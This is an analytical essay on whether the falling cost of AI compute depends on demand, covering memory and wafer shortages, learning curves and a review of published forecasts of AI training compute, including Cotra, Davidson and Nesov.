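For example, GPU memory per dollar has grown by 9% a year since 2007. If HBM followed the same trend from $15 per gigabyte in 2025, it would cost about $10.60 in 2029. A fall from $30 back to $15 would show only that the shortage had ended. If HBM cost $7 in 2029, with fabs full and margins back to normal, the boom would probably have made it cheaper than it would otherwise have been. A price of $15 under the same conditions would be evidence against the volume explanation, at least for memory.

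Costs may have fallen because volume rose or because nodes improved for other reasons. Comparing wafer costs at one node before and after TSMC opens its new 3nm fabs would help separate these explanations, because the technology would stay nearly constant. TSMC doesn't publish those costs, so outsiders would have to infer them from its margins and from leaked prices.

### When a shortage turns into a glut

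The memory industry has gone from shortage to oversupply several times. Prices rose steeply in 2017 and again during the pandemic, and slumps followed in 2019 and 2022–2023. Both times, new capacity arrived just as customers, who had stocked up during the shortage, cut their orders. In the second slump, the largest memory makers lost money and reduced production.

There were signs of a similar turn in late 2026. Microsoft had noticed in April that PC makers were stockpiling because memory prices were rising, so some of the demand came from purchases that would otherwise have been made later. In November TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 memory revenue. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies had begun to order less server memory and storage, though others quickly took up the DRAM they didn't order.

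Flash memory is closer to a glut, because demand is shrinking while manufacturers are producing considerably more. Contract prices were rising by 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, but TrendForce expects them to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

Prices during a glut are as misleading as prices during a shortage. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to make, of which $9,300 is depreciation on a fab the owner has already built. If the market price drops to $12,000, the owner loses money overall, but less than if the machines sat idle. Computing would look very cheap for a while, but nobody would build another fab at that price.

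## How have forecasts of AI compute treated falling cost?

Most forecasts of AI compute multiply two numbers:

> training compute = money spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar

A developer that spends $1 billion at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar can train a model with 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To forecast training compute in a later year, the forecaster extrapolates spending and FLOP per dollar separately, then multiplies them. If spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half, they grow by 41% and 32% a year, and training compute grows by 87%.

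Many forecasters add a third factor for better algorithms, which reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability. The product of all three is called effective compute.

The method is popular because people can check each trend separately against data, but it assumes that FLOP per dollar doesn't depend on how many chips developers buy.

### Cotra's steady trend

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when a developer could afford it.

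Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, so the cost of an operation would fall by 24% a year. Cotra also assumed that the gains would level off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings, which would take fifty years at the initial rate.

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time for price-performance is a compromise, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Price-performance had grown more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before. Cotra thought this probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but she didn't want to project one slow decade's trend over the next eight decades when the older, faster trend had lasted much longer. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

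She acknowledged that the number was based on little research. She had interviewed no hardware experts, and called her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates.

Cotra based her spending forecast on what companies could afford. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and a large technology company could perhaps borrow 10–50% of its market value. She capped long-run spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

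### Better chips first, cheaper chips later

Cotra's trend depends only on time, but she also listed improvements that could produce it. *Transformative AI and Compute*, by Lennart Heim, a researcher with a background in computer engineering, sets them out. Together they make compute about 144 times cheaper over roughly twenty years. The last column shows how many doublings each one contributes.

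| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 22% |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 36% |
| Chipmakers' research costs spread further as progress slows | 2 | 14% |
| Purchase price spread over a longer life as progress slows | 2 | 14% |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 | 14% |

Transistors provide only about a fifth of the gain. The last three factors together provide about two-fifths, and come mostly from spreading fixed costs and making more of the same thing. So Cotra's reasoning already included the volume explanation, although her model doesn't link price to sales. All the listed factors combined give slightly less than her trend, which would make compute 256 times cheaper in twenty years.

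Heim concludes that hardware will "first get better and then get cheaper". While designers keep finding improvements, a dollar buys more computation because each new chip is faster. Once designs change less, manufacturers can make the same chip for longer and sell it for less, so compute would keep getting cheaper for a while even if chips stopped improving.

Heim also argues that Moore's law is a poor guide to AI hardware because it leaves out changes in the type of chip used. The move from CPUs to GPUs raised performance much faster than increases in transistor density did. Following Thompson and Spanuth, Heim expects demand to determine which applications get specialised chips, and places AI in the "fast lane" of applications that get them.

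The first half of Heim's sequence matches what happened from 2023 to 2025, when buyers got better value by moving to Blackwell while the price of an H100 barely fell. The second half remains untested because Nvidia still releases new designs every year or two, so it has had little opportunity to spread the cost of one design over a longer life.

### Research spending instead of time

Tom Davidson replaced Cotra's time trend in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for which Cotra had also written hers. In his model, FLOP per dollar depends on all the money that the industry has ever spent on hardware research. He fitted the relationship to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

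> growth rate of FLOP per dollar = 5 × growth rate of cumulative research spending

Cumulative spending had recently grown by about 5% a year, which implies 25% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, or a doubling every 2.8 years, close to Cotra's trend. Both percentages are logarithmic growth rates.

The two forecasts start to differ when AI becomes valuable enough to attract much more investment, a point Davidson calls "wake up". He guesses, partly by comparison with American defence and space research after the Second World War, that annual spending on hardware research then grows by 17% a year. If cumulative spending also grew by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double every ten months.

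But a faster-growing annual budget takes years to change a total built up over decades. Davidson calculates that cumulative spending would need about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. Even so, by his equation, FLOP per dollar rises 67-fold in the ten years after wake-up, compared with 12-fold if research keeps growing at the old rate and 16-fold on Cotra's trend. These figures leave out research done by AI and the delay before research reaches finished chips. His full model includes both.

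The factor of five is the weakest part of this argument. When research spending and FLOP per dollar both grow steadily, the factor is just one growth rate divided by the other, here 25% divided by 5%. As with learning curves, anything else that made chips cheaper over the same period, such as growing sales, would count as an effect of research. Davidson also doubts that the industry could use a sudden increase in research money well.

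Davidson treats the quantity of chips separately. He expects worldwide spending on compute to double about every three years after wake-up, based on chip revenue, the time it takes to build a fab, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. In his model, buying more chips doesn't directly make them cheaper, but demand and cost are linked indirectly because the same wake-up raises both chip purchases and research budgets.

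With Cotra's assumptions about how much compute is needed, Davidson's model moved the median date for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to faster growth in spending on training.

### What tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. About thirty of them answered questions that match the inputs to Cotra's model.

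| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

Over ten years, Cotra's two rates multiply training compute by 256, while the superforecasters' rates multiply it by only 12. Slower growth in spending accounts for a factor of seven of that difference, and the slower fall in price accounts for a factor of three. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. When asked directly, the superforecasters thought transformative AI was much less likely than this result implies.

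The forecasts disagree about price partly because of how the questions were worded. The superforecasters had to predict the retail price of a widely used processor, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. She also counted gains specific to AI, such as shorter number formats, which the tournament's question left out.

Another part was a mistake. Five of the eight forecasters on one team relied on outdated figures, many from an old Wikipedia article, and predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

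The superforecasters expected slow progress mostly for reasons of supply: the faltering of Moore's law, physical limits and a possible war over Taiwan. One team suggested that demand for more efficient chips might be too low. It was right that demand affects progress, but demand turned out to be strong.

### Forecasts that start from transistors

Some forecasters start from the density explanation and ask what happens to AI when transistors stop improving. In *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay written for the magazine *Asterisk* soon after GPT-4's release, Constantin accepts IBS's disputed estimate that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28nm. She gives two reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030: heat will begin to switch very small transistors on and off at random, and lithography machines will reach the limit of what light can print.

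Constantin forecasts chip speed instead of price. In her pessimistic scenario, peak speed rises about a hundredfold by 2030 and then stops rising. In a more optimistic one, manufacturers stack transistors in layers and speed rises 100,000-fold by 2040. The hundredfold rise is hard to reconcile with her statement that GPU speed doubles roughly every two years, which would give only a 16-fold gain between 2022 and 2030.

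Constantin's strictest limit comes from memory. Over twenty years, ordinary DRAM had become 30 times faster at delivering data, while chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic. She calculates that if developers allow the time spent moving data to at most double, training compute can grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

That calculation treats memory speed as fixed for the whole training run. A developer that buys more chips also buys the memory attached to them, so total memory speed grows with the number of chips. Communication between the chips takes time, but it has not limited growth to anything near threefold. Constantin was right that memory would matter. It has made AI chips more expensive, but it has not stopped developers from using more of them.

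In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps to get a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. One step is that running such an AI costs less than $25 an hour. They estimate that if it needs about as much computation as a human brain, the cost of running it has to fall at least 100,000-fold to meet that threshold.

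To see how much of this could come from hardware, they compare Nvidia's A100 with the H100, released about three years later. FLOP per dollar rose 2.1-fold, or about 27% a year, which gives a 38-fold improvement over fifteen years. They stop at fifteen years instead of twenty to leave time for manufacturers to produce the new chips in large numbers.

The 38-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation of price-performance, much like Cotra's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite density as the reason to expect a smaller gain. In the same comparison, transistors became 50% denser but slightly more expensive. The H100 systems were 3.2 times as fast as their predecessors, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to 50% more density, 40% higher clock speed, and 50% more operations per transistor in each clock cycle. They expect gains in density and clock speed to slow. TSMC was promising a density gain of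 only 30% for its 3nm process and just over 10% for 2nm, after gains of 74–88% at earlier nodes.

They were less sure about chip design. If the third part alone continued, chips would improve only about sevenfold in fifteen years. Their final range for FLOP per dollar is 10- to 100-fold, and the top end depends on "unprecedented investment" and new design tools.

So they do allow demand to affect cost, and even mention "huge economies of scale" as one way chip costs could plummet. But they treat expanding chip production as a separate step, which they give a 46% chance of success, and don't calculate how much a successful expansion would lower the price.

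### How the forecasts have held up

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's and Davidson's hardware forecasts were "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar. It compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's data and draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson's main error was to expect algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by 200%.

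Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, about three times the 3.6-fold growth they had expected. The error in forecasting algorithms accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the error in forecasting physical compute for a factor of 1.3. Part of that 1.3 comes from developers training for longer, which neither forecast included. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

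Cotra's price trend was slightly too pessimistic. It assumed an improvement of 32% a year, but AI chips improved by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, or about 40% if the newest chips are counted at 8-bit speed. Cotra had expected chips to move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has since moved to 4-bit.

Her larger error was in the starting level of FLOP per dollar. In 2022 she made three corrections, which Hadshar quotes. The A100 offered two to three times as much computing per dollar as the chip she had used as her reference. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed. Developers were also using about half of a chip's peak speed, not a third. Together these corrections multiply FLOP per dollar by 6 to 13, an increase that would take six to nine years on her trend. Two of the three had nothing to do with better chips, so even a perfect theory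 of why chips get cheaper would not have prevented those errors.

The superforecasters did much worse on spending. GPT-4's final training run in 2022 had already cost about $40 million, more than the $35 million that the median superforecaster expected for 2024. They also underestimated FLOP per dollar. Hadshar notes that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval.

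An early critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, called Cotra's model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that Moore's law turned out not to matter much. More exactly, FLOP per dollar kept growing after transistors had almost stopped getting cheaper, because of better designs and Nvidia's pricing. Cotra's trend came close to the right rate even though the causes of growth had changed, but forecasters can't use it to predict when designs and pricing will stop raising FLOP per dollar.

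The forecasts based on transistor density failed for the same reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that transistors would contribute little, but progress in price-performance sped up anyway. Constantin's limit of threefold growth by 2030 has been the least accurate. Developers would pass that limit in less than a year at the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute that Astral Codex Ten reports.

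Davidson's research equation has not had a real test yet. Chip companies increased their research budgets during the boom, but the gains of 2023 to 2025 came too soon to result from that money. His model predicts only a small change in the first few years.

Rental prices give more support to the pessimistic forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found H100s for rent at $4.76 an hour in May 2023. If cost had kept falling at the rate implied by their 27% trend, the same performance would have rented for about $2.10 in October 2026, but an H100 rented for $2.74. The comparison is rough because it sets an advertised price against an index of transactions and ignores inflation. It suggests that rental prices fell more slowly during the shortage than any of these forecasters except the superforecasters had expected, and a forecast that depends only on time cannot account for a shortage.

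### Time, density, research or demand?

The forecasts differ less in their rates than in what would make those rates change.

| Forecast | Growth in FLOP per dollar, per year | Gain over 15 years | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 32% | 64-fold | Time |
| Davidson, before wake-up | 28% | 43-fold | Research spending |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 27% | 38-fold | Time, probably slowed by density |
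| Median superforecaster | 18% | 13-fold | Time |
| Constantin | no figure | no figure | Density and memory |

None of these forecasters makes the price of a chip depend on how many the industry sells. Those who mention economies of scale use them to justify a trend or the top of a range, so forecasting higher sales doesn't change the price they predict.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra's model used one fixed number for the time it takes the price of compute to halve, rather than a range that can change over the years. A range would express the uncertainty better. But if the forecaster drew price and spending independently, the model would still miss the connection between them, because it could pair a spending boom with any price.

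Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation released in 2025, follows Davidson in letting investment in hardware research improve FLOP per dollar. It also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add computing capacity quickly. Demand can therefore raise the cost of compute in the short run, as it did in 2026, and lower it later through research. The AI Futures Model, as first released in December 2025, instead takes the growth of compute as an input and focuses on how fast AI can improve its own software. Users can enter a slowdown in compute, but they must decide whether falling investment would also make each dollar buy less.

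## How does a forecast change if cost depends on demand?

If the price of compute depends on sales, a forecaster can't extend spending and FLOP per dollar as two separate trends. An illustrative example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that FLOP per dollar improves by 20% a year for reasons unrelated to sales. Suppose also that manufacturers learn from practice, so that cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, as it did for airplanes and within single generations of DRAM. Then:

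> yearly growth in FLOP per dollar = 1.2 × (yearly growth in cumulative output)^0.32

Growth here is a multiple, so 50% growth is 1.5.

| | Cumulative output grows 50% a year | Cumulative output grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of practice, per year | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar, per year | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Gain over ten years | 23-fold | 8-fold |

Suppose that AI spending stops growing and growth in cumulative output drops from 50% to 10%. A forecaster who sets spending growth to zero but keeps the old price trend will expect compute per dollar to rise 23-fold, when it would rise only 8-fold. The forecast overstates compute per dollar, and therefore training compute, by a factor of about 2.7. At the slower rate, developers would need almost five more years to reach the forecast level.

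The size of the error depends on the learning rate. After ten years, the forecast would be 1.6 times too high at a rate of 10%, and 4.3 times too high at 28%, the best-known figure for chips.

A learning rate of 20% is probably too high over a whole decade, because DRAM makers carried little of their experience from one generation to the next. This makes the effect of demand look too large. But the example also makes the effect look too small by treating the other 20% a year as independent of sales, although sales help to pay for new designs and process nodes.

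### Counting the same gain twice

The trend of 1.37 a year comes from past data, so it already includes the savings from practice. A forecaster who multiplies it by a learning effect of 1.14 counts those savings twice and gets 1.56 a year. After ten years, the forecast will be 3.7 times too high. To link price to sales, the forecaster first has to remove the past effect of sales from the trend.

That is difficult because nobody knows how large the past effect was. Nordhaus showed that fitted learning rates are generally too high. In the example's fast-growth case, fitting Wright's law without allowing for the independent progress of 20% a year gives a learning rate of 41% instead of 20%. A forecast that adds the independent progress to this 41% rate counts that progress twice, and FLOP per dollar appears to grow by 64% a year.

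An inflated learning rate can also make a forecast too pessimistic. If output growth slows to 10% a year and the forecaster relies on the 41% alone, they will forecast only a twofold gain over ten years, about a quarter of the true eightfold gain.

The formula's match with recent data is a coincidence, so it doesn't prove much either. If cumulative output doubles every year, the formula gives growth of 50% a year, and Epoch AI measured 49% for 2023–2025. But most of that measured growth came from new designs and Nvidia's pricing.

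### Counting silicon instead of dollars

Another way to forecast training compute leaves out prices and counts the chips that factories can make:

> training compute = performance per area of silicon × area produced × share used for the training run × training time

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) used this approach for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected performance per area to grow 1.35-fold a year. Nvidia's planned Rubin chip was to be about six times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but use 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per area would grow 2.5-fold in three years. Dividing by area avoids counting a larger chip twice, as both a better chip and more silicon.

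Dean expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory lines would roughly double their capacity each year, but the products would become harder to make. The leading AI company's share of the world's AI compute would grow 1.5-fold a year. The three factors multiply to give the leading company about 3.4 times as much compute each year.

Dean expected the world to have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If one company used 15% of them and put a fifth of its share into a single 100-day training run at 40% of peak speed, it could train a model with about 10²⁸ FLOP.

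The forecast of total output has been close so far. In Dean's figures, yearly production of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Counting silicon makes it easier to see which gains will run out. Neither a company's share of the world's chips nor AI's share of wafers can grow forever. Dean thought wafers would not limit AI chip production before the end of 2027, because AI would need at most about 40% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm capacity by then. After that, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

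The wafer shortage came early. TSMC could make 160,000–175,000 3nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode, and still couldn't fill its orders. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, that shift would give AI chip designers over 40% more 3nm wafers, but taking the rest would then add only another 16%.

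After that, AI's supply can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity. TrendForce cites an estimate that TSMC will be able to make 180,000 3nm wafers a month in late 2026, and expects 3nm and 2nm capacity together to exceed 400,000 by 2028. If we assume, for illustration, that TSMC can also make 80,000 2nm wafers a month in late 2026, its combined capacity would have to grow from 260,000 to 400,000 in two years. That is a factor of 1.24 a year, almost the same as Dean's 1.25.

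Dean's method still depends on assumptions about cost, because someone has to pay for the silicon. In Dean's figures, the full cost of owning compute equal to one H100 falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. But the average chip also improves over that period. The cost for the same area of silicon as an H100 rises from about $33,000 to $36,000, even though factories make eight times as much silicon. So Dean's forecast includes no saving from the rapid growth in volume.

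### Two forecasts for the years after 2028

The two methods were compared in an online discussion of what happens when AI companies can no longer increase their spending. It began with *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post in which Vladimir Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had roughly 24,000 A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times as much computing power.

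Most of that growth came from spending. The cost of the largest system was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was just about possible, but the 2030 figure only if AI had become far more valuable by then.

If spending stops growing in 2028, training systems will grow only through better price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. They would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

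A commenter who used the same three factors as Dean thought this was too pessimistic. In the commenter's forecast, the leading company's share stops growing, but chip production still grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per area 1.2-fold, so compute grows 1.56-fold a year.

Nesov then reconsidered the assumption that spending would stay flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest cloud companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If AI investment grows similarly after 2028, the largest training system in 2050 could cost $840 billion, six times as much as in 2028. This growth of almost 1.1-fold a year would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

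| Method | Factors | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Counting dollars | 1.1 (investment) × 1.4 (price-performance) | 1.54 |
| Counting silicon | 1.3 (chip output) × 1.2 (efficiency) | 1.56 |

Both are near 1.55, down from about 3.5. Compute would double every 19 months instead of every seven.

Nesov and the commenter agreed on the total, but their factors are consistent only if silicon gets much cheaper. If a company invests 1.1 times as much each year and buys 1.3 times as much silicon, each dollar has to buy 18% more silicon every year. The full cost of a training system per unit of silicon area, including memory, networking and buildings, would fall by 15% a year, reaching about a seventeenth of its 2028 level by 2045.

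Nesov didn't expect wafers to get cheaper, because they are becoming more complicated to make. If the full cost per area stayed constant, 1.1-fold annual growth in investment would buy 1.1 times as much silicon each year. With efficiency growing 1.2-fold a year, total compute would grow 1.32-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come in about 2055 instead of 2045. Nesov's figure of 1.4 could still be right if performance per area improves faster than the commenter expected, or if the rest of the system gets cheaper.

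Spending had not begun to slow by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and training compute about 5-fold, both faster than in Nesov's calculation. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, while Nesov expected about 1.1 million at Abilene. But Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would equal 15 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion data center is expected to reach only 3.7 million by that January. Developers may have to train across several sites to stay on the trend.

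### Will margins fall, and will wafers get cheaper?

The commenter thought lower margins could explain some of the gap between the two forecasts. When demand stops growing, chip companies compete harder for buyers, so Nvidia may have to charge less. Another participant expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of its data centers by 30–60%.

Nesov replied that a fall in margins can happen only once. Avoidable margins might be at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would save less than three of the 22.5 years that the second 2,000-fold increase was expected to take. A price cut before 2029 would also make the later slowdown sharper, because more of the growth would have happened early.

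Later in the discussion, the commenter expected lower Nvidia margins to bring a one-time fourfold gain in compute per dollar. This seems too large for a whole data center. Nesov cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion, of which Nvidia's products account for $22 billion. At a 75% margin, selling those products at production cost would bring a fourfold gain on the chips alone. It would save $16.5 billion of the total, so each dollar spent on the data center would buy about 1.5 times as much compute.

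None of this saving had reached buyers by late 2026, when Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75%. Demand was still growing, so the forecast that a slowdown will force margins down has not been tested.

The commenter also expected ordinary manufacturing improvements to lower costs by about 5% a year. The evidence on wafers so far favors Nesov. TSMC planned to charge more for 3nm wafers in 2026 even as it made more of them. The price increase was partly due to the shortage, but production costs are also rising in Bajarin's model.

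Logic wafers make up far less of the production cost of current AI chips than memory does, so their price matters less than this argument implies.

### What happens to research when sales stop growing?

Another commenter asked why Nesov expected price-performance to keep improving at all. Improving chips has taken more and more research, and if spending on chips levels off, Nvidia and other companies will probably stop increasing their research budgets. The commenter thought hardware improvement would then fall to nearly zero.

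That conclusion is too strong, because researchers with a constant budget still make progress, though more slowly. On the earlier estimate from Bloom and colleagues' data, each doubling of transistor density would take about 14% longer than the one before.

Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stopped improving, but treated the historical trend as a starting point because it had continued for decades while its causes changed, and people had always found it hard to predict what would come next. Money spent between 2022 and 2030 could also lead to better chips in the 2030s. But Nesov doubted that learning from higher production would become a major cause of progress if it had not visibly been one recently.

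This delay makes it hard to observe that price depends on demand. Spending could level off in 2029 while price-performance keeps improving for several years because of research companies have already paid for. A forecaster who looked only at those years would conclude that price doesn't depend on demand.

### Does growing demand drive Moore's law?

People who discuss AI forecasts on forums have argued that Moore's law is really Wright's law, meaning that cost falls by a constant percentage every year only because production grows by a constant percentage every year. On this view, costs would stop falling exponentially if demand stopped growing exponentially.

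As Sahal showed, past data can't settle whether cost depends on demand if production grew steadily. One forum user plotted semiconductor progress up to 2010 against cumulative investment instead of time, and found that time fitted slightly better. This is weak evidence against cost depending on demand, because investment grew smoothly over the period.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, doubted that AI chips would get cheaper as personal computers had. It argued that without a huge consumer market, AI companies would have to bear most of the cost of developing their own chips. A commenter replied that if a new use for processors had enough funding, manufacturers would build more fabs. Transistors might not shrink any faster, but total compute would grow faster, and learning could keep the price from rising.

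The reply was right about total compute. AI companies became a large enough market for Nvidia to spread its design costs over millions of chips, even though few consumers bought AI chips themselves. But the commenter assumed that manufacturers would plan well for the extra demand, and they didn't expand soon enough to prevent shortages of packaging, memory and wafers in 2026.

### Can the economy keep paying for fabs?

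Rock's law, which says the price of a leading fab doubles every four years, is an objection to the idea that demand can keep lowering costs indefinitely. If the world economy doubles only every 25 years, each new leading fab costs a larger share of world output. TSMC's Fab 18 cost about $17 billion and opened in 2020, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion. At those growth rates, a single fab would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080, so companies would have to stop increasing their spending on fabs at this rate long before then.

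People who make this objection add that fab costs can stay a constant share of the economy only if progress slows about sixfold. If FLOP per dollar has doubled every 3.5 years because fabs kept getting more expensive, each doubling would take about twenty years once fab costs grew only as fast as the economy.

This calculation exaggerates the problem in two ways. It compares fab prices that include inflation with economic growth that excludes it. Fab costs have also risen more slowly than Rock's law implies. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments could slow progress in computing, lists fab prices of about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. A price of $28 billion for a recent 2nm fab implies growth of 11–12% a year since 1998, or a doubling roughly every six and a half years.

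If the economy grows by 5% a year including inflation and fab costs grow by 11%, progress would have to slow only by about half to keep fabs at a constant share of the economy. That would be a serious slowdown, but progress would continue, with a doubling time of about 7.5 years instead of 3.5.

*Slowing Moore's Law* also quotes a 2003 article by Ross, who argued that the cost of a fab matters less than the cost of the transistors it makes. On his argument, even a $100 billion fab would make sense if it produced transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion competitor. Fabs cost about $2 billion in 2003, the same as in the late 1990s, although Rock's law would have predicted $10 billion. They had also become more productive, processing 40 to 50 wafers an hour instead of 20.

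Ross is right that a fab's price alone doesn't determine the cost of a chip, but somebody still has to raise the $100 billion and sell enough chips to recover it. Manufacturers could build smaller, cheaper fabs instead, but they would lose economies of scale, and some equipment can't be made smaller. For example, the most advanced lithography machines produce light by using a powerful laser to turn drops of tin into plasma. A weaker laser would produce no useful light.

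Rock's law therefore limits the volume explanation but doesn't refute it. TSMC's revenue grew much faster than the cost of new nodes in 2025 and 2026, but no industry's revenue can grow faster than the economy forever.

### If demand grows, levels off or collapses

The illustrative model can show how different levels of demand would affect price. If yearly output has grown by 50% a year for a long time, cumulative output equals three years of production at the current rate. If yearly output then levels off, cumulative output still grows by one year's production each year. The last column assumes that progress from other sources slows from 20% to 10% a year because companies have less money for research.

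| Yearly output over the next ten years | Growth in cumulative output | Gain in FLOP per dollar | Gain if other progress also slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 50% a year | 58-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Stays level | 4.3-fold | 9.9-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Halves, then stays level | 2.7-fold | 8.5-fold | 3.6-fold |

In this model, learning is about the same whether output levels off or halves, because manufacturers keep most of what they already know. A slowdown in research makes a much larger difference.

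Demand was still growing in late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also expected its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. If this growth continues, compute may stay expensive at first. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC expects shortages through 2027. A forecast that links price to demand should then show the price of compute falling slowly during the shortage and faster once new fabs open and research starts to produce results.

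If demand levels off, the order reverses. Fabs take years to build, so those started during the boom would keep opening after orders stopped growing. Buyers would get more for their money as the shortage ended and sellers cut their margins. Price-performance could improve quickly for a few years, then slow down as the one-time savings ran out and research budgets stopped growing.

A collapse could start with the way companies finance AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their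 debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion.

The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It did not predict this, and it expected AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027. But investors' expectations were already unstable. In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices partly recovered.

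Heavy borrowing can also raise costs while the boom continues. The Bank thought that AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world, and higher rates raise the cost of fabs because their owners pay for them years before recovering the money. The effect on the cost of wafers is probably small. If the owner of a $28 billion fab pays it off evenly over five years, one extra percentage point of interest would add roughly $230 to the cost of each wafer at full capacity, compared with $9,300 for the fab itself.

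If financing collapsed, compute would probably become cheaper at first. Chips already in data centers would keep working, and bankrupt companies would have to sell or rent them for whatever buyers would pay. A developer that still had money could train a larger model than it could have afforded during the boom. Meanwhile, chipmakers with few orders would cancel new fabs and cut research.

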